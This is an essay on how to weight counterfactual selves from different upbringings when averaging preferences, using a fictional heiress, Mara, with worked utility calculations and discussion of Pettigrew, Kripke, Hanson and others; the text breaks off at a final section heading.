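# How to weight possible upbringings when averaging what a person would have wanted

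## What is being averaged, and where do the weights come in?

What a person wants depends in part on how she grew up. A woman who grew up on a farm may want land of her own, but if a couple in the city had adopted her as a baby, she might never have thought about owning any. This is awkward for philosophical views on which a person's good, or what she "really" wants, depends on what some altered version of her would want, such as one who knows more, has thought for longer, or is free of the accidents of her childhood. These altered versions can want different things. One response is to average what they want, which requires deciding how much weight each version gets. How to choose those weights is a question for philosophy and for decision theory, the study of rational choice.

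An *upbringing* is the whole course of a person's development up to adulthood, including family, place, schooling, culture and chance events such as a teacher falling ill. The *actual self* is the person as she turned out, and a *counterfactual self* is the person as she would have turned out under another upbringing. A *utility function* assigns each option a number that represents how strongly a self prefers it. The *weights* add up to one and determine how much each self counts. Averaging the selves' utilities with these weights gives a ranking of the options, called the *aggregate preference*.

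The example throughout is Mara, a fictional person who has inherited some money and can do one of three things with it: buy the family farm (F), give the money away (D) or study abroad (T). She grew up in a farming village, but she could have grown up in an academic household in the city or with a family of aid workers, and she would then have wanted different things.

| Where Mara grows up | Buy the farm (F) | Give the money away (D) | Study abroad (T) |
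|---|---|---|---|
| Farming village (her actual upbringing) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| City academic household | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Household of aid workers | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Each Mara has a different favourite. To average them, write $h$ for an upbringing, $u_h(x)$ for the utility that the self with that upbringing gives to option $x$, and $w(h)$ for that upbringing's weight. Then

$$U(x) = \sum_{h} w(h)\,u_h(x).$$

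In words: for each upbringing, multiply how much that self wants $x$ by how much that self counts, and add up the results. The option with the largest $U$ comes out on top. Childhoods also differ by degrees (family income, the age at which the family moved), and if the upbringings form a continuum $H$, an integral replaces the sum:

$$U(x) = \int_{H} u_h(x)\,dw(h).$$

A single exact upbringing may then have zero weight even though a range of similar upbringings has positive weight. Similarly, no one is exactly 170 centimetres tall, but many people are between 169 and 171.

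Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) uses a formula of this form for a related problem, in which the selves are the past, present and future stages of one life. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child may expect parenthood to change what she values, and Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted average of the utilities of all those selves. He rejects combining only their rankings, without numbers, because Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of doing so meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, and because two selves may share a ranking for quite different reasons. Mara's average instead covers several possible lives, only one of which she got to live.

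### The four ingredients

The formula has four inputs, and it is easy to argue about one while thinking of another.

We first have to decide how finely to divide the upbringings. The table has three rows, but "farming village" covers thousands of childhoods, some with good harvests and some with a father who drank. Pettigrew faces a similar problem in describing states of the world, and he adds detail until any more would not change any self's utilities. Applied to childhoods, this means splitting "farming village" until every childhood under one label leads to the same adult wants. Leaving an upbringing out has the same effect as giving it zero weight, so choosing which upbringings to include partly determines the weights.

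The average also needs a map from each upbringing to the wants it would produce. This is a causal claim, and nobody can rerun Mara's childhood to check it. It also depends on what else stays the same in the imagined history, such as whether the city Mara keeps her temperament or her sister. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, point out that the standard theories of counterfactuals build in as much overlap as they can between the imagined world and the actual one. In their own mathematics, the modeller chooses the overlap, from complete independence to complete agreement. Two people could accept the same list of childhoods and still fill in Mara's table differently because they hold different things fixed.

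The options have to stay fixed. An adopted Mara might have had no inheritance and no family farm to buy, so the table records what each self would want in the choice that the actual Mara faces. It records only wants, not beliefs. A Mara from the village might favour the farm partly because she believes it will turn a profit, and if she is wrong, there seems little reason to include her mistake in the average. Pettigrew's decision-maker likewise averages the utilities of her various selves but relies on her own current beliefs, provided they are rational.

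Most of the hidden problems come from the scale used to measure utility. Pettigrew describes the usual method for setting it, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method assigns numbers to a person's worst and best options, here 0 and 1. It then finds the gamble between those two that she likes exactly as much as the option being measured. On this scale, the option's utility is the gamble's chance of yielding the best option. The village Mara is indifferent between giving the money away for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the farm and a 40% chance of studying abroad, so D gets 0.6. The aid workers' Mara is indifferent between studying abroad for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of giving the money away and a 60% chance of the farm, so T gets 0.4.

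This works well for one self at a time, but the numbers at the two ends are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Pettigrew's comparison is with someone who averages northern temperatures in Celsius with southern ones in Fahrenheit. Suppose one replaces the village Mara's $u$ by $au + b$, with $a$ positive, which represents her preferences just as well. Her contribution to the average becomes

$$w(au + b) = (wa)\,u + wb.$$

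The term $wb$ is the same for all three options and cannot affect their order. The factor $a$ does matter, because it multiplies her weight: doubling the units in which one records her wants is the same as doubling her weight relative to the others. Weights therefore mean little until someone has fixed the units. (In Pettigrew's own problem the zero point matters as well, because different choices bring different future selves into being. Mara's three selves all judge all three options, so for her the units are enough.)

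Mara's table fixes the units by what Pettigrew calls the zero-one rule, which gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Pettigrew rejects the rule, using the counterexample of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible things that could happen. Each new horror becomes the bottom of the scale and pushes everything else up, so Michael's utility for a lemon ice cream rises merely because he has imagined something worse. Pettigrew instead asks a person to compare how far her valuation of an outcome has shifted over the years with the gap between two outcomes as she used to value them. That seems fair to ask of someone who remembers her earlier self, but it is hard to see how it could help here, since no Mara remembers having been one of the others. The zero-one rule keeps the example simple, but the table cannot show whether the aid workers' Mara would care about giving far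 more fiercely than the village Mara cares about the farm.

The weights are a probability measure, which Park and colleagues define in the standard way as a function that assigns each collection of possibilities a number between 0 and 1, assigns the whole set 1, and assigns any combination of non-overlapping collections the sum of their numbers. Many functions fit this definition, and they don't all rank the same option first. Calling the weights probabilities also doesn't settle what they represent. They can't be Mara's degrees of belief about which childhood she had, because she knows she grew up in the village, so the village would get a weight of 1 and there would be nothing to average.

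### Which of these people is Mara?

The table lists three people under the name Mara. Averaging what they want can show what Mara would have wanted only if all three are her.

McMahan's *It Might Have Been!* separates two problems of personal identity. The first, about time, is what makes a woman of sixty the same person as a certain child of six. The second, about possibility, is whether this person would have existed if events had gone differently, and who in that other history she would have been. Averaging over upbringings needs an answer to the second problem. McMahan notes that philosophers have discussed its bearing on ethics much less than that of the first.

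Saul Kripke gave a famous answer in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. He asks whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of Mr and Mrs Truman. The Trumans might have had a girl who resembled her in many ways and even ended up on the English throne, but Kripke thinks this would have been some other woman, because nobody who came from a totally different sperm and egg could have been her. Philosophers call this thesis the necessity of origin. What happens after the origin can vary, so the same woman could have become a pauper or been switched with another girl in childhood. For people, Kripke's case rests mostly on reflection about how one would describe such situations, and he concedes that this will leave many of his listeners unconvinced.

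The thesis allows Mara many different childhoods, but only with her actual biological parents. The city academics could have adopted her at birth, or a hospital could have sent her home with the wrong family, but the academics could not have conceived her. If her own parents had moved to the city ten years early, they would almost certainly have conceived a different child, from a different egg and sperm. In practice, history has to run as it actually did up to her conception and can diverge only after that. Kripke suggests in a footnote that people ordinarily think about what might have happened to a thing by keeping the actual course of the world up to some moment and letting it diverge from there.

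A rival approach, which Derek Parfit at first held, takes identity over time to consist in psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of connected mental states. No such chain connects one possible adult life to another, and McMahan, who builds on Parfit's work, argues that the only psychological relation left between them is similarity in character, values and attitudes. He thinks that the village Mara and the city Mara can be the same person, but that this matters less than one would expect. He does not use similarity to decide whether they are the same person.

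Using similarity as the entry test would tend to exclude the city Mara and the aid workers' Mara, whose disagreement with the village Mara was the reason for averaging. McMahan observes that when two lives diverge around birth, different experiences shape the person from the start, and she may end up with different traits, beliefs, values and ambitions. A softer version of the test could include every self and give more weight to the more similar ones, but that choice of weights would need its own defence. The example therefore relies on something like Kripke's test, which admits all three Maras because they share one conception, despite their different childhoods.

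### Rewinding a life and letting it run on

When we ask what Mara would have wanted after a different childhood, we imagine her life starting again from near the beginning. We could instead keep her past as it was and imagine the present Mara learning more facts, hearing more arguments, travelling and thinking for a few more years. She might decide to give the money away, but she would still have once loved the farm, whereas the Mara with a different childhood might never have cared about it.

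The best-known proposal of this developing kind, which is easy to mistake for rewinding, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper proposes giving a very powerful artificial intelligence the goal of carrying out humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would look for where the extrapolated wishes converge and support one another, and it would extrapolate and interpret those wishes as people would themselves want.

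Yudkowsky uses "had grown up farther together" to mean that people continue growing up in each other's company from where they are now, although out of context the phrase sounds like a different childhood. He does not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making her decisions alone in a padded cell, because people predictably influence each other and some of that influence makes them nicer. The AI might begin the extrapolation from a complete readout of someone's current brain state. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, Yudkowsky again starts from currently existing humans and improves their knowledge, their consideration of arguments and their understanding of themselves. Newer summaries interpret the idea the same way. *Position* (2026) describes humanity becoming more rational, knowledgeable and united, and *Positive Alignment* (2026)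 adds wisdom and more time to deliberate.

Yudkowsky did not propose averaging over childhoods, but one of his examples connects that idea to his own proposal. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and Yudkowsky asks what Fred's volition implies about the code of a friendly AI. Fred would need years of education before he could write such code, and Yudkowsky adds that different "Everett branches" of Fred would probably write different AIs. (The phrase comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into parallel versions.) All these Freds start out as the same man on the same day, but what happens to them along the way is enough to lead them to different conclusions. Yudkowsky calls this variation "spread".

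Fred's education is in effect a second upbringing, and like a childhood it could go in different ways. In the formula, $h$ ranges over childhoods if the possible lives diverge at birth, but if they diverge today, it ranges over the ways an adult might go on from here, and $u_h$ is whatever she would end up wanting. Starting from the actual adult presumably narrows the range of selves, perhaps by a great deal, since they all share one past. But more than one self remains, and if two future Maras disagree about the farm, we need weights to average their wants, just as we do when averaging over childhoods.

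## Why give any weight to selves who never existed?

The simplest choice is to give all the weight to the actual self. Mara's village upbringing gets a weight of 1, the other two get 0, and the aggregate preference is what the village Mara already wants, so she buys the farm. Anyone who says it doesn't matter what Mara would have wanted has in effect chosen these weights. They are also convenient, since nobody has to guess what a city childhood would have done to her or compare one Mara's units with another's. Every other choice gives some influence to versions of Mara who never existed, and that needs a reason.

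### The argument from contingency

The usual reason is that Mara's upbringing was an accident. Growing up in a village made her want the farm, but it didn't make her a better judge of what to do with an inheritance. So there is no more reason to count her wants than those of the Maras with other upbringings, and all of them should count.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, accepts that our moral views depend on our upbringing, but says it is up to us whether to move towards the views we might have held. His essay *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) traces moral views to genes, culture and experience, and even to things as trivial as tiredness or yesterday's film. He notices that people often lose their sense that a moral view is simply right once they imagine growing up differently and rejecting it, but he thinks they don't have to. Without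 genes or a history there would be no person left to value anything, so he doesn't treat the arbitrariness as a bias to remove. He keeps his own views, and reports that he already held the core of them, that reducing extreme suffering matters overwhelmingly, by the time he was 19.

Even if no Mara's wants have a better claim than any other's, it doesn't follow that we should pool them. We could instead let each Mara go by her own wants, or conclude, as a nihilist would, that none of their wants matter. Pooling requires a further principle, perhaps that accidents shouldn't affect what is good for a person. That principle looks false. If Mara had turned out to be allergic to hay, that would also have been an accident, but it would have been a good reason not to buy a farm, and we wouldn't want to average in the wants of the Maras without the allergy.

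Tomasik tentatively suggests letting many different minds reflect in many different ways, discarding the moral views that prove unstable, and perhaps weighting the rest by how often they come up. But he points out that the counts depend on which minds we start with. If those are arbitrary constructions, minds that want more suffering might be about as common as minds that want less. If we instead weight the starting minds by how often evolution produces them, he expects most to end up wanting less suffering, because that norm would be useful in many societies. He sees a similar problem with simulating other childhoods, because what someone ends up believing probably depends on which ideas she meets before her views harden, which in his informal experience happens at around 25. So the procedure can't produce weights until we have chosen some to start with, and he doesn't adopt it.

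His essay also contains a good reason for giving weight to other people's values, which is that people who want different things can often all do better by cooperating. The resulting compromise weights each party roughly by bargaining power. (Tomasik is happy to compromise on these terms but doesn't want to call the result right, because animals and others without power get so little.) The benefits of cooperation give Mara a reason to take her neighbours' wants into account, but not those of the city Mara, who can't offer her anything or cause her trouble.

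### By what standard?

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Formative Youth*, applies the point about accidents to himself. His best guess is that his altruism began with *He-Man* and similar cartoons, whose lessons he didn't keep separate from the rest of life, as other children did. He later read novels about heroes who save the world. He can defend his adult choices with utilitarian arithmetic, but he suspects that the novels partly explain why the arithmetic moves him. He suggests that when several well-developed philosophies are available, something a person read as a child may decide which one they take up.

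He doesn't conclude he should discount these values. He thinks adults can recheck the factual beliefs they picked up as children, and he has rejected many of his own. But he doesn't see how to start again with ideals and tastes, and asks in the comments where his personality was supposed to come from if not from sources like these.

The economist Robin Hanson took a different view in the same comments. He agreed that childhood had shaped his tastes and values, but he saw no good reason to expect them to be especially good and said he would let them change as far as he could. Carl Shulman then asked what standard Hanson would use to pick out the good tastes and values to be open to. Yudkowsky said he had the same question, unless Hanson only meant that he wouldn't resist changes that came naturally.

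Shulman's question is hard for anyone who wants to escape their upbringing. If Hanson judges new values by his present standards, his upbringing still strongly influences the result, because it helped form those standards. If he uses no standard, he will drift towards whatever values he happens to meet next, which are no less accidental than those he met as a boy. Averaging avoids having to decide which Mara has the best values, but someone must still decide how much each Mara counts, and Shulman could ask the same question about that decision.

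### Beliefs have something to be right about

The argument from contingency has more force against beliefs. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Katia Vavova uses "irrelevant" for factors that don't bear on the truth of what we believe. Growing up in one community rather than another is no evidence about God or presidential candidates, yet it affects what people think about both, sometimes in the opposite direction, as when very religious parents raise a staunch atheist. White, in *You just believe that because*, asks which discoveries about the causes of a belief should make someone revise it if she holds it for reasons. Suppose that Oxford graduates tend to accept some philosophical thesis, Harvard graduates tend to reject it, and both groups can argue well for their side. Either group would be uncomfortable to learn that the choice of university made the difference. But almost everything that causes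 a belief is missing from the believer's justification for it, so a cause's absence from the justification can't by itself be a reason to give the belief up. Philosophers disagree about whether learning of such causes is ever a reason to give up a belief.

Hanson has a much more demanding argument, which he sets out with some mathematics. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that someone starts with before seeing any evidence. In standard models everybody knows everybody's prior, which leaves no room for an agent to wonder how she came to have hers. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, makes room by imagining a *pre-agent* for each agent. The pre-agent doesn't yet know which priors nature will hand out, and has probabilities of its own (a *pre-prior*) both for ordinary events and for who gets which prior. Write $p_i$ for agent $i$'s prior and $q_i$ for her pre-prior.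 Hanson's condition, which he calls *pre-rationality*, is that for every event $E$,

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N) = p_i(E).$$

In words, if the pre-agent learned exactly which priors everyone had received, its probability for $E$ should equal the probability agent $i$'s own prior assigns to $E$. The agent treats the process that created her as evidence, and her prior must match what that evidence supports.

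The only prior on the right-hand side is $p_i$, so once the pre-agent knows agent $i$'s prior, learning anyone else's prior gives it no further information about $E$. But agent $i$'s own prior has to be informative. She must think that she would have received a prior more favourable to $E$ only in circumstances where $E$ was more likely.

Pre-rationality requires a person to believe a lot about the origin of her own prior. Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If both are pre-rational, each must think that the process that formed her own prior tracked the size of the universe, and that the process that formed her colleague's did not, except to the extent that her colleague's prior was correlated with hers. They can't attribute the difference to ordinary genetic inheritance, which works the same way for both of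 them and is unrelated to the size of the universe. Likewise, a woman would be no more likely to inherit a gene for optimism in situations that called for optimism, so she shouldn't be more optimistic than her sister merely because she has the gene. Hanson concludes that agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. He doesn't assume that their pre-priors are the same, only that each agent's own beliefs are consistent.

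Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, has a simple example that causes trouble for this, which the AI researcher Abram Demski discusses in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will start out believing that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or with probability 1/3. Take the next coin that someone tosses in front of the robot. Pre-rationality requires

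$$q(\text{heads} \mid \text{prior } 2/3) = 2/3, \qquad q(\text{heads} \mid \text{prior } 1/3) = 1/3.$$

But the programmer's coin is independent of the next one, so learning how it landed shouldn't change the probability of heads, and both left-hand sides must be equal. A robot that knows how it was made therefore can't satisfy the condition. Dai thinks this counts against the condition. Demski thinks something is wrong with the robot, even though it breaks no law of probability. He agrees with Dai, however, that Hanson doesn't explain how the robot should repair itself.

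In this case, if the programmer's coin was fair, the robot can easily fix the problem by averaging the two priors it might have received, with a weight of 1/2 each, and believing that heads has probability 1/2. This is Mara's formula applied to beliefs instead of wants. The robot gives weight to a self that never existed because only a coin toss decided which prior it received.

Why should averaging improve a belief? In the discussion below Demski's post, one commenter imagines people who get their priors from dice. For each proposition a person rolls a die and divides the result by ten, so her prior is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6, and the average prior is 0.35. The commenter doesn't see why 0.35 is any better than the number one rolled. Another replies that averaging removes the scatter while leaving any shared bias as it was. To check this, let $t$ be 1 if the proposition is true and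 0 if it is false, and let $r$ be the prior that someone rolls. Her expected squared error is

$$E[(r-t)^2] = (0.35 - t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r),$$

and $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is about 0.03. Somebody who switches to 0.35 gets rid of that last term whether the proposition is true or false. It's a modest gain (0.35 may still be a terrible estimate), but it is a gain.

### Does the argument carry over to wants?

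There is no $t$ for Mara's wish to own a farm. If her three selves were three noisy measurements of something, then averaging them would bring her closer to it on average, but on the views that this kind of averaging is meant to serve, there is nothing there to measure. (Someone who thinks that there are objective facts about what is worth wanting can disagree. She should then care about which upbringings make people good at noticing those facts, which leads to idealised weights.)

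We can still try to write a version of Hanson's condition for wants by imagining a pre-Mara who doesn't know which childhood she will get, and requiring every Mara to value what the pre-Mara would value after finding out. New information changes someone's probabilities but not what they value for its own sake, so all three Maras would need the pre-Mara's utility function and would have to want the same things. Any difference in their wants would violate the condition, so it doesn't give us weights for combining different wants. It also doesn't specify what the pre-Mara wants, and she hasn't had a childhood from which to get any wants.

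According to Demski, Dai thinks that if the argument applies to probabilities, it should also apply to utilities, while Hanson thinks it shouldn't apply to utilities. Dai doubts the argument, so he is not recommending that everybody want the same things. Demski finds it reasonable for two people who learn that they differ only because of genetic chance to do something like averaging their beliefs, but not their values. He is somewhat uncomfortable with this distinction because the line between beliefs and values is blurry.

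The blur has a precise source. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and as Hanson's *Rationality Requires Common Priors* mentions, one can rescale both. Suppose that one farmer thinks there is a 10% chance of drought, which would cost her 20 units, and a 90% chance of a good harvest, which would bring her 8. Another farmer thinks that the chances are 20% and 80%, and that the drought would cost her 10 and the harvest bring her 9. Planting is worth the same to both of them:

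$$0.1(-20) + 0.9(8) = 0.2(-10) + 0.8(9) = 5.2.$$

The two farmers will always make the same choices if their utilities for every other option differ by the same factors (half as much in a drought, 9/8 as much in a good year). Nobody could tell from those choices whether the farmers differ in what they expect or in what they care about.

So some apparent wants may be beliefs, which Mara can check. But her table is supposed to leave beliefs out, and Hanson's argument doesn't apply to the wants that remain.

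### What the actual self has going for it

Suppose Mara learns for certain that a city childhood would have made her want to study abroad. This is a fact about her, much like the fact that she would have had a different accent. She may find it interesting, and may even let it sway her as an adviser's opinion might. But it's hard to see how it could oblige her to do anything. If nothing outside people determines what is worth wanting, it would be strange if people who never existed could determine it for her.

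This reply seems right about who decides, but the weights are about whose wants the decision should serve. A trustee decides alone but still has to consider the beneficiaries. The reply also applies to Mara's actual wants. Her desire for the farm is also a fact about her, and she can step back from it and ask whether to go along with it.

Her attachment to her own history is a separate consideration. In *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, Golub imagines believing, with good reason, that his life would have been better for him, by his actual standards, if his parents had emigrated to France when he was a child. Yet he doesn't regret that they stayed. This is partly because of his attachments, since in France he would never have met his spouse or his friends and probably wouldn't have become a philosopher. He attributes the rest to what he calls biographical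 identity. On his account, some events, including painful ones, have made people who they are, and people can be glad of their actual lives for that reason without thinking that the events were good.

Golub's explanation privileges the actual self. He notes that in France he would reasonably have had other attachments, but that only his actual attachments affect what he can now reasonably value in this special way. If Mara loves this particular farm, where she learned to drive a tractor and buried two dogs, she has a reason to buy it that no other Mara shares. She has much less of a reason of that kind if she would just like to own some land.

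David Velleman goes further, and Golub thinks he goes too far. Velleman holds that the selves that properly concern a person are those she can reach from the inside, through memory or anticipation. She has no such link to a self who never existed, so Mara should care no more about the fate of the city Mara than about a stranger's. Golub replies with the case of Sonya, whom every PhD programme rejected and who now has a dull office job. Sonya can surely wish, for her own sake, that she had got in, but on Velleman's view that wish is confused.

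Golub's defence of the actual self is weaker than Velleman's and more believable, but it doesn't support a weight of 1. He holds only that it is permissible to prefer one's actual life, and that someone who cares less about her own history may reasonably regret not having had a better life. He grants that a sceptic could dismiss the preference as status quo bias, and doesn't expect to persuade such a sceptic. His account is also about looking back. A woman can be glad of her years in a city and still be ready to leave it, and Golub says that in deciding about the future we should aim for what is best. Mara's decision about the inheritance is about the future, so she can be entirely glad that she grew up in the village and still sell the tractor.

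### Letting the actual self count for more

A middle course gives the other selves some weight but the actual self more. Pettigrew discusses such uneven weights at length, but for the past, present and future stages of one life. He finds very few constraints on them, and those he accepts seem to him more moral than rational. Mostly he offers considerations that a person might want to use, all developing Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected. Two selves may be connected because one made sacrifices that benefit the other, or because they share memories, beliefs, experiences or values.

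Pettigrew argues that we may give weight to what our past selves wanted because they made sacrifices for us, though the philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide anything partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's first example, Roshni's late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and hoped that she would go to university. It seems perfectly reasonable for Roshni to let that hope tip the balance. In his second, Blandine worked for years towards a life in music, lost interest two weeks ago, and now has to choose between joining a friend's band and taking a physics degree. Her earlier selves studied hard at school so that they could support themselves as musicians. Without that work, she would have no place on the physics course. Pettigrew thinks she may give their wishes some weight for the same reason that Roshni may give weight to her grandmother's.

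The city Mara never gave up anything for anyone. Pettigrew also relies on the claim that we can benefit the dead by bringing about what they valued while they were alive, and the city Mara had no life in which to value anything. One could reply that she is the same person as the village Mara, so the benefit goes to somebody real, but that person is the village Mara, who doesn't want it.

Shared memories do better, at least for some upbringings. A Mara whose family moved to the city when she was fifteen would share fifteen years of village life with the actual Mara, but a Mara whom the academics adopted at birth would share none. Weights based on shared memories would therefore favour lives that split off late. Shared values can connect Mara to any of her counterfactual selves, including the adopted one, but they give the most weight to the selves who already agree with her. The average will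 then mostly repeat what she already wants, which largely defeats the purpose of consulting other selves.

Pettigrew's formula leaves out counterfactual selves. For each way the world might turn out, it averages only over the selves who exist at some time in that world. Selves in different possible futures enter the calculation only through the probability of those futures. Mara is certain that she didn't grow up in the city, so the Mara who did gets no weight.

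One of his considerations does support a middle course over equal weights. He denies that rationality requires a person to weight all her past, present and future selves equally, because this could alienate her from her own decisions. That worry seems greater when the other selves never existed. A future self will at least have to live with the decision, but if the village Mara gives away her inheritance because what she would have wanted after two other childhoods outweighs what she wants, only she has to live with the result.

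None of this determines how much extra weight the actual self should get, and the amount can change the result. Suppose the village Mara gets a weight of $v$ and the other two split the rest equally. The farm then scores $v$, giving the money away scores $0.8 - 0.2v$, and studying abroad scores $0.7 - 0.7v$, which is always less than giving. Buying the farm comes first only if $v$ is more than two thirds. Mara therefore buys the farm at 0.7 but gives the money away at 0.6, even though her actual self outweighs the other two combined in both cases.

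## Can the choice of weights alone decide the answer?

In Mara's case, it can. Her three selves want the same things in every row of this table. Only the weights change, and a different option comes first in each row.

| Weights (village, city, aid workers) | Farm (F) | Give away (D) | Study abroad (T) | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.47 | D |
| Realistic: 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.17 | F |
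| Idealised: 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.84 | T |

Under the realistic weights, for instance, giving the money away scores $0.8(0.6) + 0.15(0.6) + 0.05(1) = 0.62$. The exact weights in the last two rows are invented, but someone might choose similar ones for understandable reasons. Mara's parents were farmers, so a village childhood was by far the most likely, and someone who thinks that children do best in a house full of books will favour the city. Supporters of the three sets of weights would give Mara three different answers about what she would have wanted, even if they agreed completely about how each upbringing would have affected her.

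With only three selves, we can work out the result for every possible set of weights. Write $c$ for the city Mara's weight and $a$ for the aid workers' Mara's. The village Mara gets the rest, and the averages are

$$U(F) = 1 - c - a, \qquad U(D) = 0.6 + 0.4a, \qquad U(T) = c + 0.4a.$$

Studying abroad comes first when $c$ is more than 0.6, and the farm comes first when $c + 1.4a$ is less than 0.4. Otherwise, giving the money away comes first or there is a tie. If we draw all the possible sets of weights as points in a triangle, giving the money away comes first in about 73% of the area, studying abroad in 16% and the farm in 11%. But measuring by area treats all sets of weights alike, which is itself a choice about how to weight them, so the 73% doesn't show that giving is the safe choice.

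### What no weights can do

The difference between two options' averages is

$$U(x) - U(y) = \sum_h w(h)\,[u_h(x) - u_h(y)].$$

If every self prefers $x$ to $y$, all the brackets are positive. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the sum is positive too, and no choice of weights can put $y$ ahead. If the selves disagree, some choices of weights put $x$ ahead and others put $y$ ahead, because we can give all the weight to a self who prefers either option (or nearly all, if every self has to count for something). Mara's selves disagree about every pair of options in her table.

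With more than two options, an option can also lose under every choice of weights even though it beats each of the others under some choice. Suppose Mara could also buy a weekend cottage near the village, worth 0.7 to the village Mara, 0.25 to the city Mara and 0.3 to the aid workers' Mara. The cottage scores higher than the farm if the city Mara gets all the weight, and higher than giving or studying if the village Mara does. But no choice of weights makes it beat all three at once.

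To see why, suppose Mara tosses a fair coin, buying the farm on heads and giving the money away on tails. The toss is worth 0.8 to the village Mara, 0.3 to the city Mara and 0.5 to the aid workers' Mara, so all of them prefer it to the cottage. The toss therefore scores higher than the cottage whatever the weights. Its score is midway between the scores for buying the farm and giving the money away, so at least one of those options must also score higher than the cottage.

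In general, an option can come first under some weights, perhaps in a tie, exactly when no lottery over the other options is better for every self. Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove this for many kinds of choice in *Dominance and Optimality*. The result is best known from game theory, where a player's probabilities for her opponents' moves take the place of the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives that version, in which a strategy is a best response to some probabilities unless another strategy, or a random mixture of strategies, is better against everything the opponents might do. Cheng and Börgers point out that one can also read the probabilities as the weights a social planner gives to the members of a society, who here are the three Maras.

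The coin toss shows how to prove one direction: if every self prefers some lottery to an option, that option can't come first. For the other direction, take an option $x$ that never comes first, and call the others $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. For each set of weights $w$, list how far each of the others is ahead of $x$:

$$\big(U_w(x_1) - U_w(x),\; \ldots,\; U_w(x_n) - U_w(x)\big).$$

Each list is a point in $n$-dimensional space. With finitely many selves, the points for all possible weights form a closed, bounded and convex set, which means that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Since $x$ never comes first, at least one number in every list is positive. So the set never touches the region where all the coordinates are zero or less, which is also convex. By a standard theorem of geometry, a flat surface then fits between the two. The direction perpendicular to that surface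 gives numbers $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$, none of them negative, which we can scale to add up to one, and for every set of weights

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,\big(U_w(x_i) - U_w(x)\big) > 0.$$

We can treat these numbers as the chances in a lottery. The inequality holds even when a single self gets all the weight, so every self prefers this lottery to $x$. For the cottage, one such lottery is the coin toss, with chances of 1/2 for the farm, 1/2 for giving and 0 for studying.

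Two small examples, which Cheng and Börgers present as games, show what this means for compromises. Suppose there are two selves, and each values her own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. A compromise that both value at 0.4 can never come first, because a coin toss between the two favourites is worth 0.5 to each. A compromise that both value at 0.7 comes first as long as neither self has more than 70% of the weight.

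Some options can only tie for first. Suppose that Mara could give through a charity that wastes some of the money, and that only the aid workers' Mara minds, so its utilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. This option can tie with giving directly if the aid workers' Mara has no weight, but it can't come first alone, because that would require every lottery over the other options to be worse than it for at least one self.

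### How far the weights have to move

How wrong can the weights be before the answer changes? We first need a way to measure how far apart two sets of weights are. The *total variation distance* is the share of the total weight that we would have to take from some selves and give to others to turn one set into the other:

$$d(w, w') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h |w'(h) - w(h)|.$$

Now write $g(h) = u_h(x) - u_h(y)$ for how much more a self wants $x$ than $y$. Changing the weights from $w$ to $w'$ can change the average of $g$ only by a limited amount:

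$$\Big|\sum_h w'(h)\,g(h) - \sum_h w(h)\,g(h)\Big| \le \big(\max_h g(h) - \min_h g(h)\big)\, d(w, w').$$

To prove this, we move the weight a little at a time. Moving an amount $m$ from self $h$ to self $k$ changes the average by $m\,[g(k) - g(h)]$. The difference in brackets can't be larger than the spread between the highest and lowest values of $g$, and the total weight we have to move is $d$.

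When the farm is compared with giving, the gap $g$ is 0.4 for the village Mara, −0.6 for the city Mara and −1 for the aid workers' Mara, a spread of 1.4. Changing from equal to realistic weights moves 0.467 of the weight, all of it to the village Mara, so the average gap can change by at most $1.4 \times 0.467 = 0.65$. It goes from −0.40 to 0.18, a change of 0.58. The change would have been larger if all the weight had come from the aid workers' Mara, whose gap is furthest from the village Mara's.

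We can also use the result to measure how secure each winner is. Under equal weights, giving leads studying by 0.27, and the spread for that pair is 1, so at least 0.27 of the weight would have to move for studying to catch up, and 0.29 for the farm to catch up. The farm's win under the realistic weights is much less secure. It leads giving by only 0.18, and moving 0.13 of the weight from the village Mara to the aid workers' Mara would produce a tie. Suppose two people both want realistic weights and give the city 15%, but one thinks the chance of a childhood with aid workers was 5% and the other thinks it was 20%. They will disagree about whether Mara should buy the farm.

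The weights matter much less when the selves nearly agree. If the three Maras differed by no more than 0.1 in how strongly they preferred one option to another, changing the weights could move the average of that preference by at most 0.1.

### Weights and units

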